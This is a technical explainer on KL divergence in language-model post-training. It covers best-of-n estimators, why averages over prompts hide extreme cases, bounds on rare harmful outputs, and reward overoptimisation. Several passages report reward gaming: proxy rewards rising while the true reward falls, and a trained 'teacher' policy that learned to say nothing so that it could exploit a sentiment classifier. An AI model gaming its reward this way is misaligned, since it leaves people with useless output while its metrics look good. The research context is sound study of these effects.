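Beirami and colleagues tried the estimator on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, sampling at a temperature of 1. They picked four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset: turn a sentence about rain into a yes/no question, describe the function of a computer motherboard, name the capital of France, and give three tips for staying healthy. In one experiment, the reward was the response's log-probability under the reference model. In the other, it was the response's negative length, so shorter responses scored higher.

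Two of the prompts, including "What is the capital of France?", had few likely responses. For these prompts, the estimate was well below the original formula, which was already loose at n of about 20. The estimate was very close to a tighter upper bound, for which the researchers used 100 samples to bound the probability of the best response. The negative-length reward gave similar results.

These tests confirm that the error occurs with a real model, but four hand-picked prompts are not enough to establish how common it is. Both rewards probably also make the error larger than usual. The first is higher for likely responses by definition, and the second is higher for short responses, which also tend to be likely. A reward model that gives detailed answers higher scores would select less likely responses, for which the original formula is more accurate.

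#### Rewards with ties

The estimator can be far too high when many responses have the same reward. Suppose a program gives a solution to a mathematics problem 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Half of the reference policy's solutions are correct, and each solution is so long that its exact wording is very unlikely. At n = 16, d_n(ε) is 1.835 nats, but the true divergence is 0.693 nats, the same as for the coin. The true value is lower because the best-of-n policy breaks ties at random, so it changes only the share of solutions that are correct and not the relative probabilities of the correct solutions.

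With a pass-or-fail reward, one can calculate the divergence from the pass rate p. The returned response passes with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^n, and

D(x) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

For a pass rate of 25% and n = 16 this gives 1.32 nats.

### A mixed set of prompts

The value of D^μ for best-of-n therefore depends on the prompts after all. Take a test set in which half of the prompts are open-ended and the other half have two equally likely answers. At n = 16, the divergences are about 1.835 and 0.693 nats, so

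D^μ = 0.5 × 1.835 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 1.26 nats.

The original formula gives 1.835 nats for the whole set, which is 45% too high. If two-answer prompts made up 90% of the set, the average would be 0.81 nats, but the formula would still give 1.835.

Raising n to 1,000 increases the average to 3.30 nats, while the formula gives 5.91. All of the increase comes from the open-ended prompts, since the divergence on the others has already reached its limit. Gui and colleagues consider the continuous approximation mild because they expect diverse responses with no dominant one. That expectation is reasonable for essays and conversation, but less so for multiple-choice benchmarks. For a mixed set, it is best to apply the estimator to each prompt, average the results, and report a standard error over prompts, as for any other policy.

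### Sampling until a response is good enough

Some systems don't fix the number of draws. They keep drawing responses until one reaches a reward threshold and then return it, a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. Let w(x) be the probability that a response from π_ref reaches the threshold. The procedure removes all other responses without changing the relative proportions of the acceptable ones, so

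D(x) = log(1/w(x)).

The expected number of draws is 1/w(x). If the threshold admits the top 1/n of responses, the procedure takes n draws on average and has a divergence of log n. That is almost one nat more than best-of-n in the continuous limit, for the same average compute. The procedure's forward KL is infinite because it never returns a response below the threshold.

The number of draws is itself enough to estimate the divergence. If the first acceptable response came on draw M, the estimate is the harmonic number

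H_(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1),

or zero if M = 1. A success on the second draw gives 1 nat, on the fifth 2.08, and on the tenth 2.83. Beirami and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased. A short way to see it is that the term 1/k appears in the sum only if the first k draws all failed, which has probability (1 − w)^k. Therefore

E[H_(M−1)] = Σ_k (1 − w)^k / k = −log w.

The more obvious estimate, log M, is too low. For w = 0.5 its mean is 0.508 nats, while the true divergence is 0.693.

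Because H_(M−1) is unbiased, one run per prompt is enough to estimate D^μ. Its standard deviation is about 1.28 nats when w is small, so over 1,000 prompts this noise contributes 0.04 nats to the standard error. Taking the logarithm of the average number of draws would overestimate D^μ. Suppose the acceptance rate is 1 in 2 on half of the prompts and 1 in 50 on the other half. The average divergence is (0.693 + 3.912)/2 = 2.30 nats, but the average number of draws is 26, and log 26 is 3.26.

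With a fixed threshold, D(x) varies widely across prompts because some have many acceptable responses and others almost none. Practical systems usually have to stop after some number of draws. If they then return the best response so far, the resulting policy is different, and neither log(1/w) nor H_(M−1) gives its exact divergence.

### Selecting block by block

Mudgal and colleagues apply selection while the model is generating a response. Their method draws n continuations of B tokens each, keeps the one that a scoring network rates highest, and repeats from there until the response ends. The user doesn't have to wait for n complete responses, and the method reaches high rewards with a smaller n than selection among complete responses.

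Each block is a best-of-n choice in its own context, so its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. By the chain rule, the divergence of the whole response is the expected sum over blocks. For a response of L tokens, the number of blocks is L/B, rounded up, which gives

D(x) ≤ E[⌈L/B⌉] · (log n − (n − 1)/n).

Beirami and colleagues prove this for each prompt, and Mudgal and colleagues use the average over prompts. For n = 6, each block adds at most 0.958 nats. With blocks of 32 tokens, the bound is 0.958 nats for a 20-token answer and 9.58 nats for a 320-token answer. If a test set contains equal numbers of both, the bound on D^μ is 5.27 nats. So the bound depends on the prompts even in the continuous limit, where the divergence of ordinary best-of-n does not.

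The lengths must come from responses that the blockwise method produced. In one experiment, Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, so lengths from the reference policy would have made the bound too low. They found that blockwise selection with n = 6 produced about the same length and KL as ordinary best-of-n with n = 50. Both KL values are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't show whether the true divergences are similar. The bound for n = 50 is 2.93 nats, which corresponds to about three blocks at n = 6.

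The blockwise bound is probably looser than the bound for whole responses, because short passages repeat much more often than long ones. For example, the reference policy might continue a line of code one way 95% of the time and another way 5% of the time. Choosing the best of six samples then adds 0.05 nats if the scoring network scores the common continuation higher, and 0.25 nats if it scores the rare one higher. Even the larger figure is about a quarter of the 0.958 nats that the bound allows.

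### Choosing at random in proportion to reward

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses, but it selects one at random, with higher probabilities for higher rewards. Response i has the weight λ_i = exp(r_i/β)/Σ_j exp(r_j/β), where a small β makes the choice nearly the same as ordinary best-of-n. As n grows, the policy approaches the KL-regularised optimum π*. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study its divergence, and Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, show how to estimate an upper bound from the weights alone:

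D̂ = Σ_i λ_i log(n·λ_i)

If four responses have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.446 nats. Phan and colleagues prove that the estimate's average over many batches is at least the true divergence, and exceeds the divergence of π* by less than log 2. The true divergence is never greater than that of π*. In an artificial example with eight possible responses, where they could calculate everything exactly, the average closely followed the true value. An earlier bound from Aminian and colleagues depends only on n, β and the range of the rewards, so it gave the same value whether the high rewards went to common or rare responses.

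This method is less suitable for ordinary best-of-n. When one response has all the weight, D̂ equals log n, which for large n is nearly one nat higher than the value given by the original formula.

### Selecting from a fine-tuned model

The formulas so far measure the divergence from the model that generated the n responses. If a developer applies best-of-n to a fine-tuned model but wants the divergence from the original model, they must add a second term, by the identity for intermediate models. This term is the average log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the original's over the returned responses, and the developer can compute it directly.

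As with successive stages of training, adding the divergence from fine-tuning to the divergence from selection gives the wrong total. In the two-response example, best-of-4 raises the probability of the favoured response from 0.9 to 0.9999, a divergence of 0.105 nats from the fine-tuned model. Adding the 0.368 nats from fine-tuning gives 0.473 nats, but the actual divergence from the original model is 0.692 nats, because selection favours the same response as training did.

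Mudgal and colleagues used such a sum when they combined blockwise selection with a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They reported a total of about 5 nats, with 2.5 from training and 2.5 from selection. If both stages favoured the same responses, training probably contributed more than 2.5 nats. But the figure for selection was an upper bound, so the reported total could be too low or too high.

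## Reading the average: what it hides about single prompts

A D^μ of 0.51 nats fits two very different models. One has a divergence of 0.51 nats on every prompt. The other has 0.01 nats on 99% of prompts and 50 nats on the rest:

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.51 nats

The first model may have moved by 0.51 nats on every prompt. On a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference, that is enough to raise the probability of one of them to 95.5%. The second model is almost identical to its reference on most prompts, but on one prompt in a hundred its average log-ratio is 50 nats, which corresponds to a response about 5 × 10^21 times as likely as it was under the reference.

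A small test can miss the difference. A random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the 1%. In that case, the estimate is 0.01 nats, with a standard error close to zero if the per-prompt divergences are accurate.

### How many prompts can lie far above the average

Because D(x) is never negative, a known average limits how many prompts can have a large divergence. Prompts at or above a threshold t contribute at least t times their share to the average, and the others can't bring it back down. This gives Markov's inequality:

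share of prompts with D(x) ≥ t ≤ D^μ/t

When D^μ = 0.51 nats, at most 5.1% of prompts can have a divergence of at least 10 nats, and at most 1.02% can have a divergence of at least 50. The second model almost reaches the limit at 50 nats, so improving the bound would require knowing more than the average.

The bound is too weak to be much use for rare prompts. It guarantees that fewer than one prompt in 10,000 reaches 10 nats only if D^μ is below 0.001 nats. The film-review model of Amini and colleagues averaged 6.76 nats, so the bound guarantees only that at most 68% of prompts reach 10 nats.

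### What the divergence allows for one bad output

Suppose that some responses to a prompt are bad, for example because they contain working instructions for a poison. The reference policy produces a bad response with probability q, and π does so with probability p. The chain rule splits the divergence into a part for whether the response is bad and a part for which response it is:

D(x) = kl(p, q) + p·K_bad + (1 − p)·K_other

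kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

K_bad is the divergence between the two models' distributions over bad responses alone, and K_other is the same for all other responses. Neither can be negative, so

kl(p, q) ≤ D(x).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality: sorting or otherwise transforming data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use it to limit the probability of an event under one distribution when its probability under another is known. For an output that the reference produces once in 10,000 responses, the limits are these:

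| D(x) in nats | Highest possible p |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.51 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 15.5% |
| 5 | 61.5% |
| 9.21 | 100% |

Even a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a 38-fold increase in the output's probability. Making the output certain requires a divergence of at least log(1/q), which is log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. If that happens on one prompt in 1,000 and nothing changes elsewhere, D^μ rises by as little as 0.009 nats. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts and one response each, the standard error was 0.35 nats, so an increase of this size would be too small to detect.

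By the inequality, a small D(x) rules out a large increase in bad outputs, but a large D(x) doesn't imply one, because it can come entirely from K_other, for example through a new format or a longer explanation.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues also prove a version for averages. Let p̄ and q̄ be the rates of bad outputs over all prompts from μ. Then kl(p̄, q̄) ≤ D^μ, and the definition of a bad output may differ from prompt to prompt. The table therefore also holds with D^μ in the left column and the overall rate in the right. If the reference produces bad outputs at an overall rate of one in 10,000, a model with D^μ = 0.51 nats produces them at an overall rate of at most 8.8%. A simpler formula needs no equation solving:

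p̄ ≤ (D^μ + log 2)/log(1/q̄)

It gives 13.1% in this case. For D^μ above about 8.5 nats it gives more than 100%, which is no limit at all.

### Uneven drift from a single β

Training can spread the divergence very unevenly across prompts even when they all have the same penalty weight β. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the closed-form solution multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β) on every prompt. This also follows from the equations in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026). The solution leaves the relative proportions within the correct answers and within the wrong answers unchanged. Both K terms are therefore zero, and D(x) equals kl(p, q), where p is now the success rate after training and q is the rate before it.

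For β = 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of e^4, or 54.6:

| Success rate before | Success rate after | D(x) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0054 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.355 | 0.99 |
| 0.06 | 0.777 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.9998 | 0.009 |

The divergence is largest for prompts with a base success rate of about 6%. It is small for prompts the model already solves 99% of the time, because little can change. It is also small when the base success rate is tiny, because multiplying the odds of success by 55 still leaves success rare, so most responses come from nearly the same distribution as before.

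If a third of the prompts have each of the base rates 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, D^μ is 0.53 nats. Replacing the hard prompts with easy ones would lower the figure without any change in β or in the training method. (Best-of-n is uneven for a different reason: on prompts with few likely responses, its divergence soon stops growing.)

The numbers differ for GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each prompt, but they still depend on the prompt's difficulty. Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that the success rate under repeated GRPO updates converges to a value that is higher than the reference policy's success rate and depends on both that rate and the KL penalty.

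Some methods make the spread more uneven on purpose. Matrenok and colleagues study training for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They prove that its optimal policy is the same as that of ordinary training with a separate penalty weight for each prompt:

β_eff(x) = β / [k(1 − p)^(k−1)]

The effective penalty is strong when p, the success rate of the optimal policy, is high, because a further attempt then seldom adds anything, and weak when p is low. With k = 4 and the same β of 0.25, the divergence falls from 0.60 to 0.05 nats on the prompt with a base success rate of 0.5, and rises slightly from 0.99 to 1.04 nats on the prompt with a base rate of 0.01. This is meant to keep training from focusing on problems the model can already solve.

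*ARES* (Chen, Guo et al., 2025) also sets the penalty weight by difficulty, and relaxes it further in passages where the model stays uncertain about the next tokens for some time. In a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about images and text, adding this flexible penalty to GRPO raised the average score on four visual mathematics benchmarks from 53.4 to 54.7. An uneven divergence may therefore be what the developers wanted, provided the large values fall on prompts where they meant to change the model's behavior.

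### Limiting the average or every prompt

One way to prevent hidden extremes is to limit D(x) on every prompt. Researchers in reinforcement learning considered this before anyone applied it to chat models. They measured the KL between the policies before and after an update in each state. A state is the situation in which the policy acts, like a prompt with the response so far. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved that an update cannot lower the expected reward if it maximises an estimate of the new reward minus a suitable multiple of the largest KL in any state. They judged a separate constraint for every state impractical because there are too many states, so they limited the average KL instead. In their experiments, this worked about as well as limiting the maximum.

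A limit on the average KL does limit how much the average of a bounded score can change. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a worst-case guarantee for the expected reward from the average KL alone. The argument also applies to prompts. For any score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its mean on one prompt to √(D(x)/2). The average of these square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the mean score over μ can change by at most √(D^μ/2). For example, if D^μ is 0.02 nats, an average helpfulness score can change by at most 0.1.

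Single prompts are another matter. The next table compares the two kinds of limit, both set at 0.51 nats. The bad output has a probability of one in 10,000 under the reference on every prompt:

| What the limit permits | On the average | On every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of the bad output | up to 8.8% | up to 8.8% |
| Its rate on a single prompt | 100%, on up to 5.5% of prompts | up to 8.8% |
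| Success on a problem with a base rate of 1% | 100%, on up to 11% of prompts | up to 22.5% |

Both limits permit the same overall rate, but only the per-prompt limit prevents the bad output from becoming certain on some prompts. The last row shows the drawback of the per-prompt limit. With β = 0.25, training raised the success rate on such a problem from 1% to 35.5%. A limit of 0.51 nats on every prompt would prevent this increase, because small divergences on easy prompts couldn't offset a larger one on a hard prompt.

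Safety researchers disagree about a similar choice, whether to limit the expected cost of harmful responses or the cost of each response. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) warns of "safety compensation", in which very safe responses offset unsafe ones, so the model still meets the limit on expected cost. The paper also acknowledges that finding a model that is safe on every prompt–response pair is extremely hard, if possible at all. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) limits the expected cost because enforcing safety for each sample would turn training into a brittle effort to reduce the single worst violation.

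Limits on KL in individual contexts are feasible when the software can enforce them during training. *TROLL* (2025) uses a projection to adjust each next-token distribution so that its KL from the previous policy's distribution stays below a threshold. This limits the size of each update but not the total divergence from the original model, which can still grow with the number of tokens and updates.

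#### Twenty nats spent on silence

A limit on the total KL for each conversation can still allow a drastic change. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the open model Mixtral-8x7B as both the student and the reference. The policy earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. Its architecture kept the KL for the whole 256-token conversation within a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats.

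With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy, which played the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the budget. After that, the reference model also gave silence a high probability, so further silences added almost no KL. GPT-3.5-turbo compared these conversations with those of the untrained model and judged the untrained model's better 88.7% of the time. When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the budget at 20 nats, a larger share of the teacher's turns was empty, although the KL per token was lower. For this reason, they advise developers to watch the total KL.

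The 10-nat policy also drifted towards silence, with less success. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always produce an output that the reference produces in only one of every e^10 (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that the policy was probably more than 10 nats away from the human behaviour that the reference had learned to predict. Their explanation is that a good predictor must assign some probability to simple behaviour it has never seen, and reward training can steer the policy towards it. The event bound therefore has to use the reference model's own value of q rather than the rate at which people would do the same thing.

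### Rare failures and KL: the ALE method

If q and p are both tiny, measuring them directly takes a lot of compute. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, propose a method that takes less and uses KL as a guide. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write a secure comparison of two secret tokens. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. A sample of 2,000 responses typically contains no failures, so the failure rate is probably below 0.15%, but this isn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning reduced it.

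The method has three steps:

1. Amplify: reverse the fine-tuning. For each next token, take the difference between the base and the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities, multiply it by a number α, and add the result to the base model's log-probability. Then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the base model, and positive values make the suppressed failure more common.
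2. Locate: choose a value of α at which failures are common enough to count but haven't yet begun to level off.
3. Estimate: draw about 1,000 responses at that α and label the failures. The token probabilities of the failures show how fast the failure rate changes with α, and a straight line in the logarithm of the rate leads back to the base and fine-tuned models.

In the second step, Reichherzer and colleagues measure the KL divergence D of the amplified model from the base model at each α, which requires no labels. The same α changes different fine-tunes by different amounts, so the failure rates of six fine-tunes followed different curves when plotted against α. When plotted against D, the six curves roughly lined up over a range in which the failure rate rose about 10,000-fold. Three of the fine-tunes taught secure code and three taught the failure, but all six shared the same base model,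 prompt and kind of failure.

To turn D into a rough failure rate, they use the same split as above, with failures as the bad outputs. They drop both K terms and solve kl(P, q) = D for the failure rate P. They estimate the unknown base rate q from the value at which D stops growing. If nearly every response is a failure at that point, D should be log(1/q), so a plateau at 9.2 nats would suggest a base rate of one in 10,000.

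But the K terms are usually not zero. If amplification also changes which failures the model writes, by 1 nat, the plateau lies at 10.2 nats and suggests a base rate of 0.37 in 10,000. A constant error does little harm, because the second step needs only the shape of the curve. If the K terms vary along the way, they distort the shape too. The final estimate also assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate stays linear all the way back, which the KL can't confirm. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore write that the KL proxy helps to choose where to measure but "does not certify the extrapolation".

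In tests on 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Among the 12 rates for complete functions, one estimate was five times too high and another about eight times too low. The evidence covers one base model, fixed prompts, short pieces of code, and fine-tunes that changed how often the failure in question occurred. In a model trained for another purpose, changes unrelated to the failure could make up most of D, so the six curves don't justify inferring a failure rate from D^μ.

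### What to report beside the mean

A few more statistics would have separated the two models from the start of this section:

| Statistic over prompts (nats) | 0.51 on every prompt | 0.01 on 99%, 50 on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 4.97 |
| Median | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 95th percentile | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.51 | 50 |

Reporting a standard deviation with the mean is better than reporting the mean alone. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives one method's KL as 120.1 nats with a variation of 29.7 across prompts. It measures that KL along the reference model's responses, however, so the figure is not D(x). When the standard deviation is several times the mean, as in the right-hand column, a few prompts must account for most of the divergence. The median and high percentiles then show how few. In that column, these prompts lie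 above even the 95th percentile, so a large test set also needs the 99th and 99.9th percentiles.

The same statistics are worth reporting for each family of prompts. Kini and colleagues note that models often lose trustworthiness on families that developers don't use to test abilities. A family of 200 safety prompts would make up only 1% of a pool of 20,000 and might not affect any percentile below the 99th, but it can be given its own median and maximum.

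Estimating percentiles takes more responses per prompt than estimating the mean. In the earlier example, response noise would raise the standard deviation of single-response estimates from 5 nats to 11.2, and the highest estimates would mostly reflect unusual responses. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces this noise, as does the Rao-Blackwellized estimator in most cases. The prompts with the highest estimates are worth measuring again with new responses, because selecting the highest values favours those that are too high by chance. Somebody should also read the responses, since the divergence doesn't measure whether a change is harmful.

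The maximum should be reported with the number of prompts, because it tends to rise as the sample grows. If none of 1,000 random prompts exceeds 10 nats, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the prompts in μ do, assuming the values of D(x) are accurate. This bound is much tighter than the 5.1% that Markov's inequality gives for an average of 0.51 nats. Still, 1,000 random prompts have a 37% chance of missing a kind of prompt that makes up one in 1,000, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Collecting extra prompts of the rare kinds that matter takes fewer prompts, as with a reweighted average, and a larger sample from μ doesn't help with prompts that μ never draws.

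## Comparing methods by reward and divergence

Comparing two training methods by reward alone can be misleading, because one may have reached a higher reward by moving much further from the reference model. Researchers therefore plot reward against divergence. Each trained model or selection procedure gives one point, with D^μ on the horizontal axis and the average reward, or the win rate against the reference, on the vertical axis. Both must be averaged over the same prompts. Varying a setting that controls how far the policy moves gives a curve. For best-of-n this setting is n, and for reinforcement learning it is the penalty weight β or the number of training steps.

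If one method's curve lies above another's at every divergence, the first method earns more reward for the same divergence and reaches any given reward with less divergence. Yang and colleagues say that the higher curve dominates the other. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much divergence the developer will accept.

A fixed reward, reference model and set of prompts determine the highest possible curve of reward against divergence. Mroueh identifies the policy that reaches this curve under a limit on D^μ as the KL-regularised optimum π*, with the same β for every prompt. Suppose half of the prompts have two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, and on the other half every response earns the same reward. With D^μ limited to 0.184 nats, the best policy diverges by 0.368 nats on each prompt of the first kind and not at all on the rest, which raises the probability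 of the response with reward 1 to 0.9. A policy limited to 0.184 nats on every prompt raises it to only 0.79, so it falls below the highest curve even if its training worked perfectly.

### Proxy and gold reward

A higher reward is an improvement only if the reward measures what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when it does so imperfectly. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO),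 a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They scored the results with both the proxy and the 6-billion-parameter reward model.

As the divergence grew, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

They plotted the rewards against d, the square root of the KL. The square root is a natural scale because KL grows with the square of a small change. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.55 has a divergence of 0.005 nats, and raising it to 0.6, twice as far, has four times that. On this scale, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

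Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gold reward would peak at 4 nats, or n of about 147, and the gain would fall to zero at 16 nats. With the same values, the reinforcement learning formula would peak at about 400 nats, so the two methods' coefficients can't be compared with each other.

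Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold reward well. The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they don't expect it to hold for very small divergences.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold reward and so gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

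### Why reinforcement learning used more KL

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same reward, and its gold reward began to fall at a higher KL. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods search. Best-of-n only chooses among the reference model's responses, and its KL grows roughly with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty, the KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

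"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. For example, a best-of-n policy at 10 nats may be well past its peak while a reinforcement-learning policy at 10 nats is still improving. Policy changes unrelated to the reward, such as a new way of formatting answers, add KL without increasing reward. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

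Despite this warning, the curves are still useful because they show how much reward each method obtained per nat. But equal KL doesn't imply an equal risk of overoptimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n.

Most of their training runs had no KL penalty. Adding one increased the proxy reward at a given KL but didn't measurably improve the gold reward at that KL. The penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping training earlier would. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

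### A ceiling that grows with the square root of KL

Mroueh proves that the square root is more than a convenient scale. When very high rewards are rare enough under the reference policy, no method can gain more than a fixed multiple of √KL. One can derive this from the identity behind the KL-regularised optimum, KL(π‖π*) = D(x) − E[r]/β + log Z(x). The left side is never negative, so for every β > 0

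E_π[r] ≤ β D(x) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), so it depends on how often the reference produces high rewards. Suppose that the rewards are sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then β log Z(x) is at most the reference's mean reward plus σ²/(2β), and

gain in reward ≤ β D(x) + σ²/(2β).

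The right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2D(x)), which gives

gain in reward ≤ σ√(2D(x)).

If σ is the same for all prompts, the average gain is at most σ√(2D^μ), because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. If σ varies across prompts, the same bound holds with σ replaced by its root mean square.

A better algorithm can't exceed this ceiling, which rises only if the reference policy produces high rewards more often. For somewhat heavier (sub-gamma) tails, Mroueh's bound has an extra term c·KL, where c measures how heavy the tail is.

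The ceiling alone doesn't explain why the gold reward falls, so Mroueh also assumes that the proxy overestimates the gold reward by an amount that grows with the divergence. The bound on the gold gain of the KL-regularised optimum then becomes σ√(2KL) − δ·KL, where δ sets the rate of overestimation and the second KL is for the policy that is optimal for the gold reward. If both KLs were equal, the bound would have the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n. The derivation shows how overestimation could make the gold reward peak, but the overestimation itself is an assumption.

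### How close best-of-n comes to the ceiling

For normally distributed rewards, π* reaches the ceiling exactly. It shifts the whole distribution of rewards upwards by some amount s, at a KL of s²/(2σ²). The gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of n normal draws, so the two are easy to compare. The next table gives gains in standard deviations of the reward and assumes that every single response has a negligible probability, as in the usual best-of-n formula:

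| n | KL (nats) | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, highest possible | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.175 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Best-of-n achieves 91% to 94% of the highest possible gain in these rows. Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a simplified model where tokens are independent and each adds its own amount to the reward. When n equals e^Δ, the per-token KL between best-of-n and the best policy within Δ nats of the reference model goes to zero as responses get longer. In numerical trials with random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000.

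The win rates in the table come from Gui and colleagues. A win rate is the probability that a response from the policy scores higher than a response from the reference policy to the same prompt. For best-of-n it is n/(n + 1), because the reference's response has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of all n + 1 draws. Gui and colleagues prove that the highest win rate for a given KL comes from a policy that weights each response by exp(c·u), where u is the share of reference responses it outscores and c sets the strength of the weighting. Best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below this optimum at n = 2, and the gap is smaller for larger n.

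Gui and colleagues' definition of win rate counts a tie as a win. This makes no difference when ties never happen, but it raises the win rate when responses can repeat. On a prompt with two equally likely responses, a policy identical to the reference would have a win rate of 75%. If each tie counts as half a win, an unchanged policy scores 50% and the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1).

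Win rates are also a poor way to tell strong policies apart. From n = 64 to n = 1,000, the win rate rises by only 1.4 percentage points, while the reward in the table rises by 0.9 standard deviations.

An ideal KL-regularised policy would lie slightly above the best-of-n curve. The models that Gao and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n, so much of it must have come from changes that weren't needed to reach the reward. Most of the runs had no penalty to discourage such changes.

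Gao and colleagues calculated the KL of best-of-n with log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only an upper bound for text. This overstates the KL and makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is, so correcting the error would widen its lead. The correction is probably small for open-ended instructions, but it can be large if many prompts have only a few likely answers. If a trained model beats best-of-n in a study that uses the formula, the result is worth checking with a better estimate.

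### The heavy-tail objection

The square-root ceiling depends on very high rewards being rare under the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true utility of a response plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case very high rewards are not rare enough for the ceiling to hold, and some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, yet are no more useful than the reference model.

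Their construction is simple. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses with rewards above it to c/t, without changing the relative proportions of the responses on either side. Each of these responses earns more than t, so together they add about c or more to the mean reward. When t is large, the KL is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(r > t)),

where P(r > t) is the probability under the reference policy. Suppose that this probability is 1/t³ for t of at least 1, which is heavy-tailed, and let c = 10:

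| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | Gain in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.00003 |

The gain stays the same while the KL goes to zero. If the new share is t^(−0.8) instead of 10/t, the gain grows without limit as the KL goes to zero. With a share of 10/t and an exponential tail, log(1/P(r > t)) is proportional to t, so the KL levels off. With a normal tail, the logarithm is proportional to t², so the KL grows with t.

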